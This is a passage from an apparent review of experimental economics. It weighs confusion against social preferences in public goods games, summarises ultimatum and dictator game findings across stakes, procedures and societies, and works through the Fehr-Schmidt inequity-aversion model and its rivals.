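The restart is strong evidence that learning is not the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. Andreoni saw signs of learning among strangers, who had less reason to treat the restart as a fresh beginning with the same people. Even selfish partners might contribute at the start of a new series to encourage the others, but that motive should also have made partners more generous than strangers in the original ten rounds, and they were less generous. Other experiments have found partners more generous, and in Zelmer's meta-analysis fixed groups contributed more.

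Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995) tried to measure confusion directly, with 120 participants in three versions of the game:

- In the ordinary version, people could contribute out of kindness or confusion.
- In the "Rank" version, the experimenter paid people by their position in the group. The one who contributed least received the most, 95 cents, and the next 87 cents. The total was fixed, so contributing could not make the group richer.
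- In the third version, people earned the ordinary payoffs but also learned their rank.

Andreoni counted contributions in the Rank version as confusion and the additional contributions in the third version as kindness. By this measure, about half of the contributors gave out of confusion and half out of kindness, but confusion accounted for only about a fifth of the money. Andreoni suggested that contributions fell because of "frustrated attempts at kindness".

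The method leaves much of the behavior unexplained. Houser and Kurzban (2002) report in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* that the extra cooperation in the ordinary version over the third could come from either kindness or confusion, and that it made up about 38 per cent of total cooperation in rounds six to ten. They add that the Rank version may exaggerate confusion, because its rules are more complicated and a generous person could still contribute to raise someone else's rank.

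Houser and Kurzban tested for confusion by replacing the other players with computers. Twenty students played ten rounds in human groups of four, and 32 played with three computers each. The experimenters told the students playing with computers that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and announced the computers' total before each decision. Contributing could not benefit anyone else in these groups, but the students still gave the fund 28.6 per cent of their tokens, compared with 52.8 per cent in the human groups. If people are equally confused in both settings, confusion explains 54 per cent of contributions in the human groups.

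Contributions fell from 46 to 14 per cent when people played with computers, but only from 62 to 51 per cent when they played with other humans. Houser and Kurzban conclude that falling confusion can account for the whole decline in the human groups. But they measure social motives by subtracting the computer figures from the human ones, which gives 16 percentage points in the first round and 37 in the last. That would mean social motives more than doubled while people saw contributions fall. More likely, people understood the game sooner when playing with computers, because the instructions made the incentives clearer. There were also only five human groups, and they cooperated unusually well.

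### The same types appear with computer partners

The strategy method raises a similar problem, since a table with 21 rows can encourage people to give a different answer in each. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes an experiment at the University of Lausanne in which 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that would contribute at random. Before the game with computers, they clicked a button to confirm that they were grouped with the computer only. Two earlier studies had found conditional cooperation with computers, but they had only 40 and 72 participants and did not test the same people with humans.

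| | Human partners | Computer partners |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, as a share of the endowment | 34% | 30% |

People who cooperate out of concern for their partners should cooperate conditionally with humans and free ride with computers, but only 7 per cent of participants fit this pattern. Another 9 per cent contributed nothing with either, and 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both. Leaving the boxes blank did not cause this, because when the experimenters filled in every row with a zero beforehand, 70 per cent of people still changed some of the zeros, contributing money that the computers could not use.

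Burton-Chellew and Guérin found similar results in ordinary play with another 616 participants at Lausanne. Before the main game, 82 per cent contributed when grouped with computers, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of the endowment. In the first round with people, those who would later see only the others' contributions gave 47 per cent, and those who would see only their own earnings gave 49 per cent.

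At the end, the researchers asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should take account of what the others contribute. The answer is no, because a contributed token returns only 0.4 to the player whatever the others do. Only 25 per cent got this right, while 53 per cent said yes and 19 per cent said sometimes. These shares look similar to the usual shares of free riders and conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that the types may be differences in how well people understand the game, and that many people think it pays to do what the others do.

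### Is it confusion or habit?

Defenders of conditional cooperation can cite tests of participants' understanding. Fischbacher and Gächter started their experiment only after every student had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs, yet most students were conditional cooperators. In the Hungarian questionnaire, people who passed both comprehension questions gave much the same answers as people who failed.

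But the Lausanne participants answered control questions from the same source, and saw the right answers if they failed twice. Three-quarters of them still didn't know that the best selfish choice doesn't depend on what the others choose. Calculating earnings in an example evidently doesn't make people see which choice earns the most.

A better reason to doubt that confusion explains everything is that 75 of the 153 people who answered the final question correctly, and so apparently understood the game, had contributed to computers shortly before. Some may have wanted to avoid looking greedy, or not quite believed the instructions. Others may have acted from habit. People who do their share in everyday life are usually dealing with other people, and someone used to matching others' efforts could do the same with a computer without thinking about who benefits. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating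 Confusion with a Social Preference* cites a study in which people who said they had treated the computers as if they were human contributed more to them.

The paper replies that habit cannot be used to explain away only the results with computers, because an anonymous one-shot game with strangers is also unusual, and a habit misapplied in one could be misapplied in the other. This is a fair point, but it counts against one reading of the experiments, in which people weigh everyone's earnings and choose the result they prefer. A habit of doing one's share is still a form of cooperation, and it is quite different from not understanding the payoffs.

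Experience should help to separate the two, because misunderstanding ought to fade as people see their results. The evidence conflicts. In Zurich, students who had played ten rounds filled in their tables much like those who had not. However, Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite a 2020 study by Andreozzi and colleagues in which conditional cooperation decreased with experience.

### What happens when people cannot see their earnings

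In most experiments, people learn both what the others contributed and what they themselves earned. Low contributions from others reduce a person's earnings, so it is unclear which piece of information people are reacting to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two by varying only what groups saw after each round. Their 616 participants played nine rounds in 154 fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4.

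| Information after each round | Groups | Fall per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

The most telling comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Showing people their earnings as well as the others' contributions made contributions fall by an extra 1.5 points per round, even though anybody who understands the game can work out their earnings from what the others contributed. People who saw their earnings also improved most when they played with computers again afterwards. You would expect both results if people were learning that contributing costs them money.

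The experiment's evidence against conditional cooperation is weaker. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster when people saw what others gave than when they saw nothing. This difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise because the no-information condition had only 21 groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about half a point slower to more than two points faster, which includes effects larger than that of showing earnings. The experiment therefore shows that payoff learning matters, but it doesn't rule out that other people's behavior matters too.

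### How much each account can explain

The Lausanne figures allow a rough breakdown of the decline. In the ordinary version, where people saw both others' contributions and their own earnings, contributions fell by 3.4 points per round. About 1.0 of this occurs even when people see neither, perhaps because they reread the instructions and think again. Disappointment with others cannot easily explain that part, since people don't know what the others gave. Seeing others' contributions adds roughly 0.9, and seeing one's own earnings adds 1.5. On these estimates, learning from payoffs accounts for a little under half of the decline and reactions to other people for about a quarter, though the latter share is very uncertain. Proponents of conditional cooperation also allow for error. Gächter's *Conditional Cooperation* (2007) summarizes work by Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey in which errors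 were important and helped to explain why contributions fall.

Confusion can explain at most as much giving to people as is also seen towards computers, and perhaps less, because some giving to computers may be habit. In their first round, Houser and Kurzban's students gave computers about three-quarters as much as others gave people, and in the Lausanne strategy-method experiment the figure was 89 per cent. So most of what inexperienced players contribute is poor evidence that they want their partners to earn more.

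Estimates for experienced players are much further apart. In Houser and Kurzban's last round, people gave computers about a quarter as much as others gave humans. After nine rounds at Lausanne, people gave computers 27 to 35 per cent of their endowment, depending on what information they had seen. This was about as much as they had just been giving one another. The tests are not equivalent, because Houser and Kurzban's Arizona students had practiced against computers for ten rounds and the Lausanne participants had not.

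Participants also gave different accounts of their motives. At Lausanne, 54 per cent said they had tried to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 6 per cent said they had tried to make more than the others. Of the remaining 40 per cent, 28 said they had wanted equal earnings and 12 said they had put the group's earnings ahead of their own. Participants gave up no money by answering this way, but a minority of about that size, the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiment, kept cooperating even after hundreds of games, although it reduced their own earnings.

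## What do people offer and reject in the ultimatum game?

Proposers in the ultimatum game usually offer far more than the selfish prediction of almost nothing. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4 per cent of the money and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of the offers. High offers could come from generosity or from fear of rejection, but a responder who rejects a positive offer always loses money.

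### The first experiment

In 1977 the economist Werner Güth obtained 1,000 German marks for experiments at a workshop. He wanted to start with the simplest model of bargaining, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 21 proposers each divide a sum of 4 to 10 marks. The average offer was 37 per cent of the sum, and seven proposers offered exactly half. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

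Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that when the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. The proposers had moved somewhat closer to the selfish prediction, but the responders had not.

The 1982 paper also contains a less well-known game, which van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) describe in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. The proposer sorts five black chips and nine white ones into two piles. The responder picks a pile and the proposer keeps the other. Every chip is worth 2 to the proposer, while the responder gets 2 for a black chip and 1 for a white one. A selfish proposer puts all the black chips in one pile and all the white ones in the other. A selfish responder then takes the black pile, worth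 10, over the white pile, worth 9, and the proposer earns 18. By taking the white pile instead, the responder would lose 1 and reduce the proposer's earnings to 10.

Players give up little to punish in the game with chips, yet the prediction that players act selfishly was much more accurate there than in the ultimatum game. Van Damme's explanation is that people can see at once when an ultimatum offer is unfair, but have to work it out in this game.

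### Which offer earns the most?

The most profitable offer depends on how often responders refuse low ones. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* gives the figures needed to calculate it, from experiments that Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran with farmers in Kenya and students in the United States. Proposers could offer up to half the money in steps of 10 per cent. The earnings in the table are the share of 100 that a proposer keeps, multiplied by the proportion of responders who accept.

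| Offer | Farmers who accept | Proposer's average earnings | Students who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 60% | 54 |
| 20 | 10% | 8 | 65% | 52 |
| 30 | 52% | 36 | 85% | 60 |
| 40 | 96% | 58 | 90% | 54 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The most profitable offer was 40 among the farmers and 30 among the students. These were also the most common offers, made by about half of the farmers and about a third of the students. An entirely selfish person playing with these farmers would also have offered 40, so the farmers' higher offers don't necessarily show that they were more generous. Güth and Kocher report that across ultimatum experiments, proposers earn the most by offering around 40 per cent or an equal split.

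This doesn't show that the proposers were selfish. They came from the same population as the responders, many of whom evidently cared about fairness. They also didn't all make the most profitable offer. About a fifth of the students offered nothing, which no responder accepted. The calculation is also a weak test of the students' motives, because every offer from 10 to 40 earned between 52 and 60 on average. Offering half earned a proposer 8 to 10 less on average than the best offer, but it removed all risk, so a cautious selfish person might have chosen it.

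A selfish proposer can earn more by offering exactly half than by offering slightly less. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade*, analyzed 6,505 pairs of students who played the game in class on an educational website. They estimated that acceptance jumped by about 20 percentage points, to 94 per cent, when the offer reached exactly half. At those rates, offering 49 out of 100 would earn the proposer about 38 on average (51 × 0.74), while offering 50 would earn 47.

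### Offers that nobody can refuse

The dictator game removes the risk of rejection. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, in which 64 per cent of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3 per cent of the money. Many people give without any threat of rejection, though less than the 40 per cent typical in the ultimatum game. In 1994, Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran both games with the same procedures. When they paid participants according to their choices, proposers offered more than dictators gave, so a taste for fairness could not by itself explain the ultimatum offers.

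Subtracting the average dictator-game gift from the average ultimatum offer doesn't show that 28 points of the offer come from generosity and 12 from fear of rejection. Someone who would happily give 28, but who thinks 40 is the most profitable offer, will offer 40, and so will someone with no generosity who thinks the same. The dictator game shows that many proposers have some generosity, but not that it affects what they offer when a responder can refuse.

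In the impunity game, a responder who refuses loses their own share, but the proposer still keeps the rest. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick ran a version in 1995 in which proposers chose between an equal division and one that favored themselves. With practice, almost all chose the unequal one. This supports the view that the threat of losing money keeps many ultimatum offers high.

### Why would anyone refuse money?

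The responder moves last, so fear of what the other player will do next cannot explain a refusal. A wish to help the pair as a whole cannot explain it either, because refusing an offer of 20 out of 100 makes both players poorer. Someone who contributes to a public good, by contrast, may be giving up money so that the group earns more. Güth and Kocher therefore argue that ultimatum games challenge the assumption of selfishness more fundamentally than social dilemmas do.

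Confusion explains much of the giving in public goods games, but it is a less plausible explanation here because responders have only two options and can see exactly what each pays. They might still be careless when little is at stake, and this could produce more refusals of low offers, since refusing 10 costs less than refusing 40. But carelessness could not explain why the farmers refused 90 per cent of offers of 20 and all offers of 10, because even someone choosing at random would refuse only half.

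Rejection rates depend partly on how the experimenter asks for a decision. In some experiments, responders see an actual offer and accept or reject it. In others, which use a form of the strategy method, they state in advance the lowest offer they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that this second procedure raised the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points, after allowing for the size of the offers. Stating a minimum may draw people's attention to what they consider fair, or it may be easier to refuse money that nobody has offered yet. Researchers should not compare rejection rates from the two procedures directly.

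People also refuse less often when a refusal is unlikely to hurt the proposer. CORE Econ describes an experiment in which some proposers faced one responder and others faced two, either of whom could accept. With two responders, one who refused a low offer could not stop the other from taking it. The average accepted offer was 43 per cent with one responder and 26 per cent with two.

People may refuse low offers because they dislike unequal results, which implies that there is some minimum share a person will accept. They may also resent a proposer who chose to be unfair, in which case they should be more willing to accept the same low offer from a computer.

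### Larger stakes

Most experimenters use small sums. The median in the meta-analysis was $10, and refusing $2 to express annoyance costs a responder little. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, tested larger amounts in the Slovak Republic, where wages were low enough for researchers to afford substantial stakes. Different groups divided 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Each of the 82 proposers made ten offers, each to a different anonymous responder.

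Responders rejected 17.1 per cent of all offers at the lowest stakes, 12.1 per cent at the middle stakes and 8.8 per cent at the highest. For offers of less than half, the rates were about 26, 16 and 14 per cent. The difference between stakes was largest for moderately unequal offers. Slonim and Roth estimated that responders would refuse an offer of 25 per cent about 78 per cent of the time at the lowest stakes and 33 per cent at the highest.

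The most profitable offer, calculated from these estimates as in the table above, falls from about 45 per cent of the money at the lowest stakes to about 35 per cent at the highest. Proposers' first offers were similar at all three levels. Over the ten rounds, offers declined in the two groups with higher stakes but not in the group with the lowest, as one would expect if proposers were gradually learning how small an offer responders would accept.

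Earlier experimenters mostly found that stakes had no effect, but Slonim and Roth show that those experiments could easily have missed one. In the first round of Slonim and Roth's experiment, responders rejected 3 of 14 unequal offers at the lowest stakes, 1 of 20 at the middle stakes and 4 of 15 at the highest, with no clear pattern. Slonim and Roth also simulated many experiments in which stakes had the effect they had estimated. With only one round of data, fewer than one in twenty of these detected the effect at the usual level of significance.

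This may be why accounts differ of Lisa Cameron's experiment in Indonesia, which raised the stakes from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah. Slonim and Roth, citing a 1995 version of Cameron's paper, report no change in offers or rejections. Oosterbeek and colleagues list the 1999 version among the studies in which rejections fell. Their own meta-analysis matches the Slovak results on rejections. They also found slightly lower offers for larger sums, but offers differed by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest sums relative to income per head.

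Some responders turn down large amounts of money. In the Slovak group with the highest stakes, three responders each refused 600 crowns, about 25 hours' wages. But in 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported on an experiment in northeast India that used still higher stakes and was designed to elicit many low offers. The rejection rate approached zero as the sums grew. Responders evidently care about both fairness and money, and the prediction that they will act selfishly becomes accurate when rejecting an unfair offer would cost them enough.

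### Differences between societies

Henrich and colleagues also organized experiments in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. In results published in 2001, average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Offers were higher in societies where people relied more on market exchange. One explanation is that people who often trade with strangers develop norms for dealing with them fairly. The correlation is weak evidence that markets are the cause, because there were only 15 societies and they differed in many other ways.

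The comparison of farmers and students doesn't fit a simple link with markets either. The American students presumably relied on markets at least as much as the Kenyan farmers, but they offered less and were more willing to accept low offers. CORE Econ notes that people in rural Missouri were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to reject low offers in the same game, and that almost every proposer there offered half, so the difference isn't one between Kenya and the United States.

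In parts of Papua New Guinea, responders often rejected offers of more than half. They may have disliked inequality even when it favored them, or they may not have wanted to owe the proposer for a gift that would be hard to repay. If the second explanation is right, people seem to bring the rules of everyday life into the experiment, since nobody could collect a debt from an anonymous one-shot game.

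Differences between industrialized countries are smaller and less consistent. In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues compared Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Jerusalem, and found higher offers in the United States than in Japan. Nancy Buchan and colleagues later compared students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo and found the reverse. As Oosterbeek and colleagues point out, these experiments usually cover one city per country, so they can't distinguish a national difference from a local one.

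Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped all 75 results by region and found no significant differences in offers. But responders in Asia rejected offers of the same size more often than responders in the United States. Neither average income nor income inequality explained behavior. Of the cultural measures they tested, only respect for authority was related to offers, which were lower where respect was greater. That result comes from 13 countries and is one of several relationships they tested, so it could be a coincidence.

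### The laboratory setting

Ultimatum game results vary less than dictator game results when experimenters change the procedure. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, concluded from early research that ultimatum results are robust to changes in stakes and nationality, whereas many features of the design affect dictator results.

One such feature is whether anyone can see what the dictator does. In a dictator game that Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues reported in 1994, not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, and most dictators kept everything. Another is the set of choices. In the standard game a dictator can only give or keep, so anyone who wants to seem decent has to give something. When John List and Nicholas Bardsley, in separate experiments, also let dictators take some of the recipient's money, far fewer gave anything, although giving cost no more than before.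 If dictators cared only about how much each person ended up with, adding an option they didn't use should not have changed what they gave. Much of the 28 per cent in Engel's meta-analysis may therefore reflect what people think the experiment calls for.

Offers also depend on how the players got the money. In most experiments it is a windfall, and neither player has a better claim to it. In the 1980s Güth and Reinhard Tietz instead auctioned the two roles, and people paid about twice as much to be proposers as to be responders. Güth and Kocher report that hardly any proposers then split the money equally, and that responders received about a third of it, roughly in proportion to what the two players had paid. So the popularity of the equal split depends on the money being a windfall, but proposers still gave away substantial amounts when it was not.

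People also share differently when the experimenter describes the same division as a loss. In one common design, both players receive $10 and must then divide a loss of $10 between them, which leaves the same possible final amounts as dividing a gain of $10. Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies of such games and found that when dividing losses, dictators left recipients slightly more and ultimatum responders demanded more. These differences are hard to explain if people consider only the final amounts, whether or not they are selfish.

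Paying people may also affect the results. Most of the students studied by Lin and colleagues played for no money. They offered 36.8 per cent on average and accepted only 64 per cent of offers, a much lower rate than in the meta-analysis, perhaps because refusing cost them nothing. In the 108 observations the researchers identified from classes that used real money, the average offer was 47 per cent and responders accepted 92 per cent of offers. But these students were taking courses in experimental or behavioral economics, which may have affected how they played, so the classroom data don't show how much of the difference was due to pay.

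Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martínez tested whether choices in these games predict what the same people do elsewhere. In a 2019 study, they compared people's decisions in several games, including the ultimatum and dictator games, with their helping and giving outside the laboratory and with their own reports of past behavior. The games predicted both poorly. Some of the weakness may come from measurement, since single decisions are a noisy measure of character in either setting. Even so, a generous offer in an experiment is weak evidence of how generous that person will be in daily life.

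## Can concern for other people's payoffs explain the results?

Dictators give money away, and ultimatum responders give up money to leave an ungenerous proposer with nothing. Someone who simply values other people's earnings would give money away but would not reject the offer. In the 1990s economists began to look for a single account of both behaviors, based on social preferences, which give weight to other people's payoffs or intentions. The best-known proposal, Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (1999), keeps the assumption that players are rational and changes only what some of them value.

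### The formula

Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people are selfish and that others dislike inequity in either direction. If a player earns *x* and the other player earns *y*, the first player's utility is

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The first term is the player's own material payoff. The second subtracts α for every unit by which the player is behind (disadvantageous inequity), and the third subtracts β for every unit by which the player is ahead (advantageous inequity). For a player with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, an equal division of 100 is worth 50. Getting 80 while the other player gets 20 is worth 80 − 0.6 × 60 = 44, and getting 20 while the other gets 80 is worth 20 − 1 × 60 = −40.

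Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They keep β below 1 because they consider it implausible that someone would burn a dollar just to reduce their own lead by a dollar. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to reduce a richer player's earnings by $1.25.

In larger groups, players compare themselves with each of the others separately, and the formula averages the penalties. It ignores inequality among the others.

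### Ultimatum and dictator games

A responder who accepts *s* out of 100 gets a utility of *s* − α(100 − 2*s*) if the offer is below half. Refusing gives 0. The responder therefore accepts when the offer, as a share of the money, is at least

α/(1 + 2α).

The smallest share a responder accepts is one quarter when α is 0.5, one third when α is 1, and four ninths when α is 4, and it never reaches half. The model also implies that nobody refuses more than half, because a responder with β below 1 prefers even an offer of everything to refusing, so it cannot explain the refusals of generous offers in Papua New Guinea.

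Giving away one unit lowers the proposer's payoff by 1 and reduces their lead over the responder by 2, which is worth 2β to them. A proposer with a β above 0.5 therefore offers half even when the responder can't refuse, while one with a β below 0.5 offers only as much as seems necessary for the responder to accept.

To test whether one population could fit the results of several games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed the mix of people below, which they based on ultimatum experiments. I calculated the last two columns from the formula, assuming the proposer has 100 units of money to divide and knows the mix but not the responder's type.

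| Share of people | α | β | Lowest offer accepted | Offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | any | 33 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 44 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33 | 50 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44 | 50 |

Even the selfish proposers offer a third, because 90 per cent of responders accept it and the proposer earns 60 on average, compared with 45 from offering a quarter and 56 from offering four ninths. The average offer in this population is 43, close to the 40 that Oosterbeek and colleagues found. But responders in the model would refuse only 3 per cent of offers, while real responders refused 16 per cent. Evidently, either real proposers misjudge what responders will accept, or responders are less predictable than the model assumes.

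The formula also conflicts with two other results from these games. It sets the lowest acceptable offer as a share of the money, so even multiplying the stakes by a thousand should not change which shares people refuse. But in the Slovak and Indian experiments, people refused unfair offers less often as stakes rose. In the dictator game, the formula predicts that everyone gives either half or nothing, depending on whether their β is above 0.5. In the 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60 per cent of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest that, as people get further ahead, each extra unit of advantage may bother them more than the last. A dictator with such preferences could give something less than half.

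### The prisoner's dilemma

Take the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 3 by cooperating, with no inequity. Defecting brings 5 but also a lead of 5, so it is worth 5 − 5β. Matching the partner's cooperation is therefore at least as good when β is 0.4 or more. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so an inequity-averse player never cooperates with a known defector. With α and β both at 0.6, the player's utilities are:

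| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | −3 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 1 |

If both players have these preferences, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. For a player who believes the partner will cooperate with probability *q*, the expected utility is 6*q* − 3 from cooperating and *q* + 1 from defecting, so the player cooperates only if *q* is at least 0.8.

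That is a demanding condition. For other values of the parameters the required probability is

(1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1),

and as long as α is at least as large as β and β is below 1, it is always more than two-thirds. In real one-shot games, usually only 40 to 60 per cent of people cooperate. Either the cooperators are much too optimistic about their partners, or they mind being behind less than the model assumes. Someone with a β of 0.6 and an α of 0 would need only an even chance.

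Cooperation is easier when players move in turn, because the second player knows what the first has done. A selfish first mover who faces someone with a β above 0.4 cooperates, because cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

### The public goods game

In the game with four players and a return of 0.4, contributing one more token costs the giver 0.6 and gives each of the others 0.4. This reduces the giver's lead over each of them by 1, which is worth at most β to the giver. Anyone with a β below 0.6 therefore free rides, whatever the others do. If all four have a β above 0.6, they can sustain any equal contribution in equilibrium, from nothing to all 20 tokens.

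One known free rider is enough to end this. Suppose three players contribute equally and the fourth gives nothing. A contributor who gives one token less saves 0.6 and falls less far behind the free rider, which is worth α/3. The contributor also moves ahead of the other two, which costs 2β/3. Contributing is worthwhile only if

2β/3 ≥ 0.6 + α/3.

Since α is at least as large as β, this would require a β of 1.8 or more, above the limit of 1. If the three give different amounts, then by the same calculation the smallest contributor drops out, then the next smallest, until nobody gives anything.

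In the assumed population, the chance that four randomly chosen people all have a β of 0.6 is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent. So the model predicts almost universal free riding, although 40 per cent of people would contribute if the rest did. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of people contributed nothing in the last round. They take this as rough support for the model, and it does show that free riding can be widespread even when many people care about fairness.

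The model explains earlier rounds less well. Fehr and Schmidt say that it cannot explain how behavior changes over time, because it describes only equilibria. It also predicts that if the other three players contribute equal amounts, people with a β above 0.6 will match them exactly and everyone else will give nothing. Most conditional cooperators instead match imperfectly, which drives contributions down in Fischbacher and Gächter's simulation. A dislike of inequity also doesn't explain why people contribute when their partners are computers, unless they think of the computers as people.

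### Fair-minded people in competition

The model's most impressive result concerns a market experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. Nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. After five or six rounds the responder was getting nearly all the money, although people in the same countries divided it fairly evenly in the ultimatum game.

Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens for any values of α and β. No single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, since somebody else will win with a high offer, so even a very inequity-averse proposer does better to outbid the rest and earn a little. Similarly, when responders compete, refusing a low offer does not close the gap if a rival accepts it. This fits the much lower offers that people accepted when a proposer faced two responders. With competing responders, though, the result depends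 partly on the parameters. A proposer with a very high β would still share the money, and if every responder has an α above 0, there are also equilibria in which they all hold out for a positive offer. Purely selfish players would produce the same competitive outcomes, so the market results show only that people can care about fairness without it affecting what they do.

### Rival formulas

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000, in which a player's utility depends on the player's own payoff and on that payoff's share of the total. For any given payoff, players are happiest when their share is average. The two models usually make the same predictions for two-player games, but their predictions differ when there are three or more players. Suppose someone earns 8 while two others earn 16 and 0. Changing this to 8 for everyone would not affect that person's utility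 in Bolton and Ockenfels' model, because the person's share is a third in both cases, but it would increase it in Fehr and Schmidt's.

The models also differ on the punishment of free riders. In Bolton and Ockenfels' model, a cooperator who earns less than average can bring their share closer to the average by reducing anyone's earnings, whether that person is a free rider or another cooperator. Fehr and Schmidt regard this as a serious weakness, since people mostly punish free riders. But Bolton and Ockenfels' model has the advantage of not fixing how people trade money against fairness, so it can allow for fewer refusals at higher stakes.

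Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a different model in 2002. In its basic version, people care about their own payoff, the total payoff of the group (efficiency) and the payoff of whoever gets least (a maximin preference). Such people may help others who are already richer than they are. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a defector raises the pair's total from 2 to 5, so a player who cares enough about the total will do it. An inequity-averse player never cooperates with a defector. The basic version cannot explain why people refuse ultimatum offers, because refusing reduces the responder's own payoff and the total without helping the worse-off player. The full model adds reciprocity to explain these refusals.

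Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, set these motives against one another. They asked 376 students in Berlin to choose one of three ways to divide money among themselves and two others, knowing that the choice would count only if they drew the role of person 2. One set of options was:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
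| Person 1 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Person 2 (the chooser) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 21 | 19 |

Both models of inequity aversion predict option C, which brings the chooser's payoff closest to the others' payoffs. Concern for efficiency favors option A. In other sets of options, the chooser's payoff was in the middle, and the two inequity models predicted opposite choices.

Fehr and Schmidt's model generally predicted choices better than Bolton and Ockenfels' where the two disagreed. It did very badly when it predicted that people would choose an option that was worse for some and better for nobody. Across the experiment, both the total payoff and the payoff of the worst-off person clearly influenced what people chose. Engelmann and Strobel point out that many earlier results attributed to fairness could equally reflect a wish to increase the total payoff, because kindness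 in those games also increased it.

The design may have exaggerated how much people care about efficiency. The participants were taking an introductory economics course, and the decision sheets listed the total payoff for each option. In seven of the ten versions, the choice did not affect the chooser's own payoff, so even a very weak preference could decide it. Still, a weak dislike of inequity should have been able to decide those choices just as easily.

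All these formulas depend only on how much each person ends up with. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a broader review, also covers how people's views of a division depend on merit, luck and equality of opportunity. A formula that takes equal payoffs as the standard of fairness leaves these out, so it cannot explain why equal splits almost disappeared when Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles in the ultimatum game.

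### How large are α and β?

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The average α was 0.47 (95 per cent interval 0.30 to 0.64) and the average β was 0.33 (0.27 to 0.40), both clearly above zero. The distribution of estimates was lopsided in a way that can indicate selective publication, but correcting for this still gave averages of 0.34 for α and 0.40 for β.

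The estimates depend heavily on the task. Some researchers derive the parameters from games in which another player also makes decisions, and others from individual choices, such as those in dictator games, where the other person is passive. The last column shows the result of applying the ultimatum formula to each average α.

| | α | β | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population | 0.85 | 0.32 | 31% |
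| All estimates in Nunnari and Pozzi | 0.47 | 0.33 | 24% |
| Estimates from games | 0.83 | 0.23 | 31% |
| Estimates from individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 | 16% |

α more than triples when the other person has a decision to make, which should not happen if it measured only a dislike of being behind. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that in games α also reflects reciprocity, since a responder who refuses a low offer may be retaliating as well as reducing inequality.

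The evidence also counts against the assumption that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. In 83 of 140 pairs of estimates, α was no larger than β. Almost 40 per cent of the estimates of α were zero or negative, and a negative α means that people are glad when someone richer gains. These results fit the concern for efficiency in the Berlin experiment. They would also make cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma easier to explain, because people who don't mind being behind risk less by cooperating.

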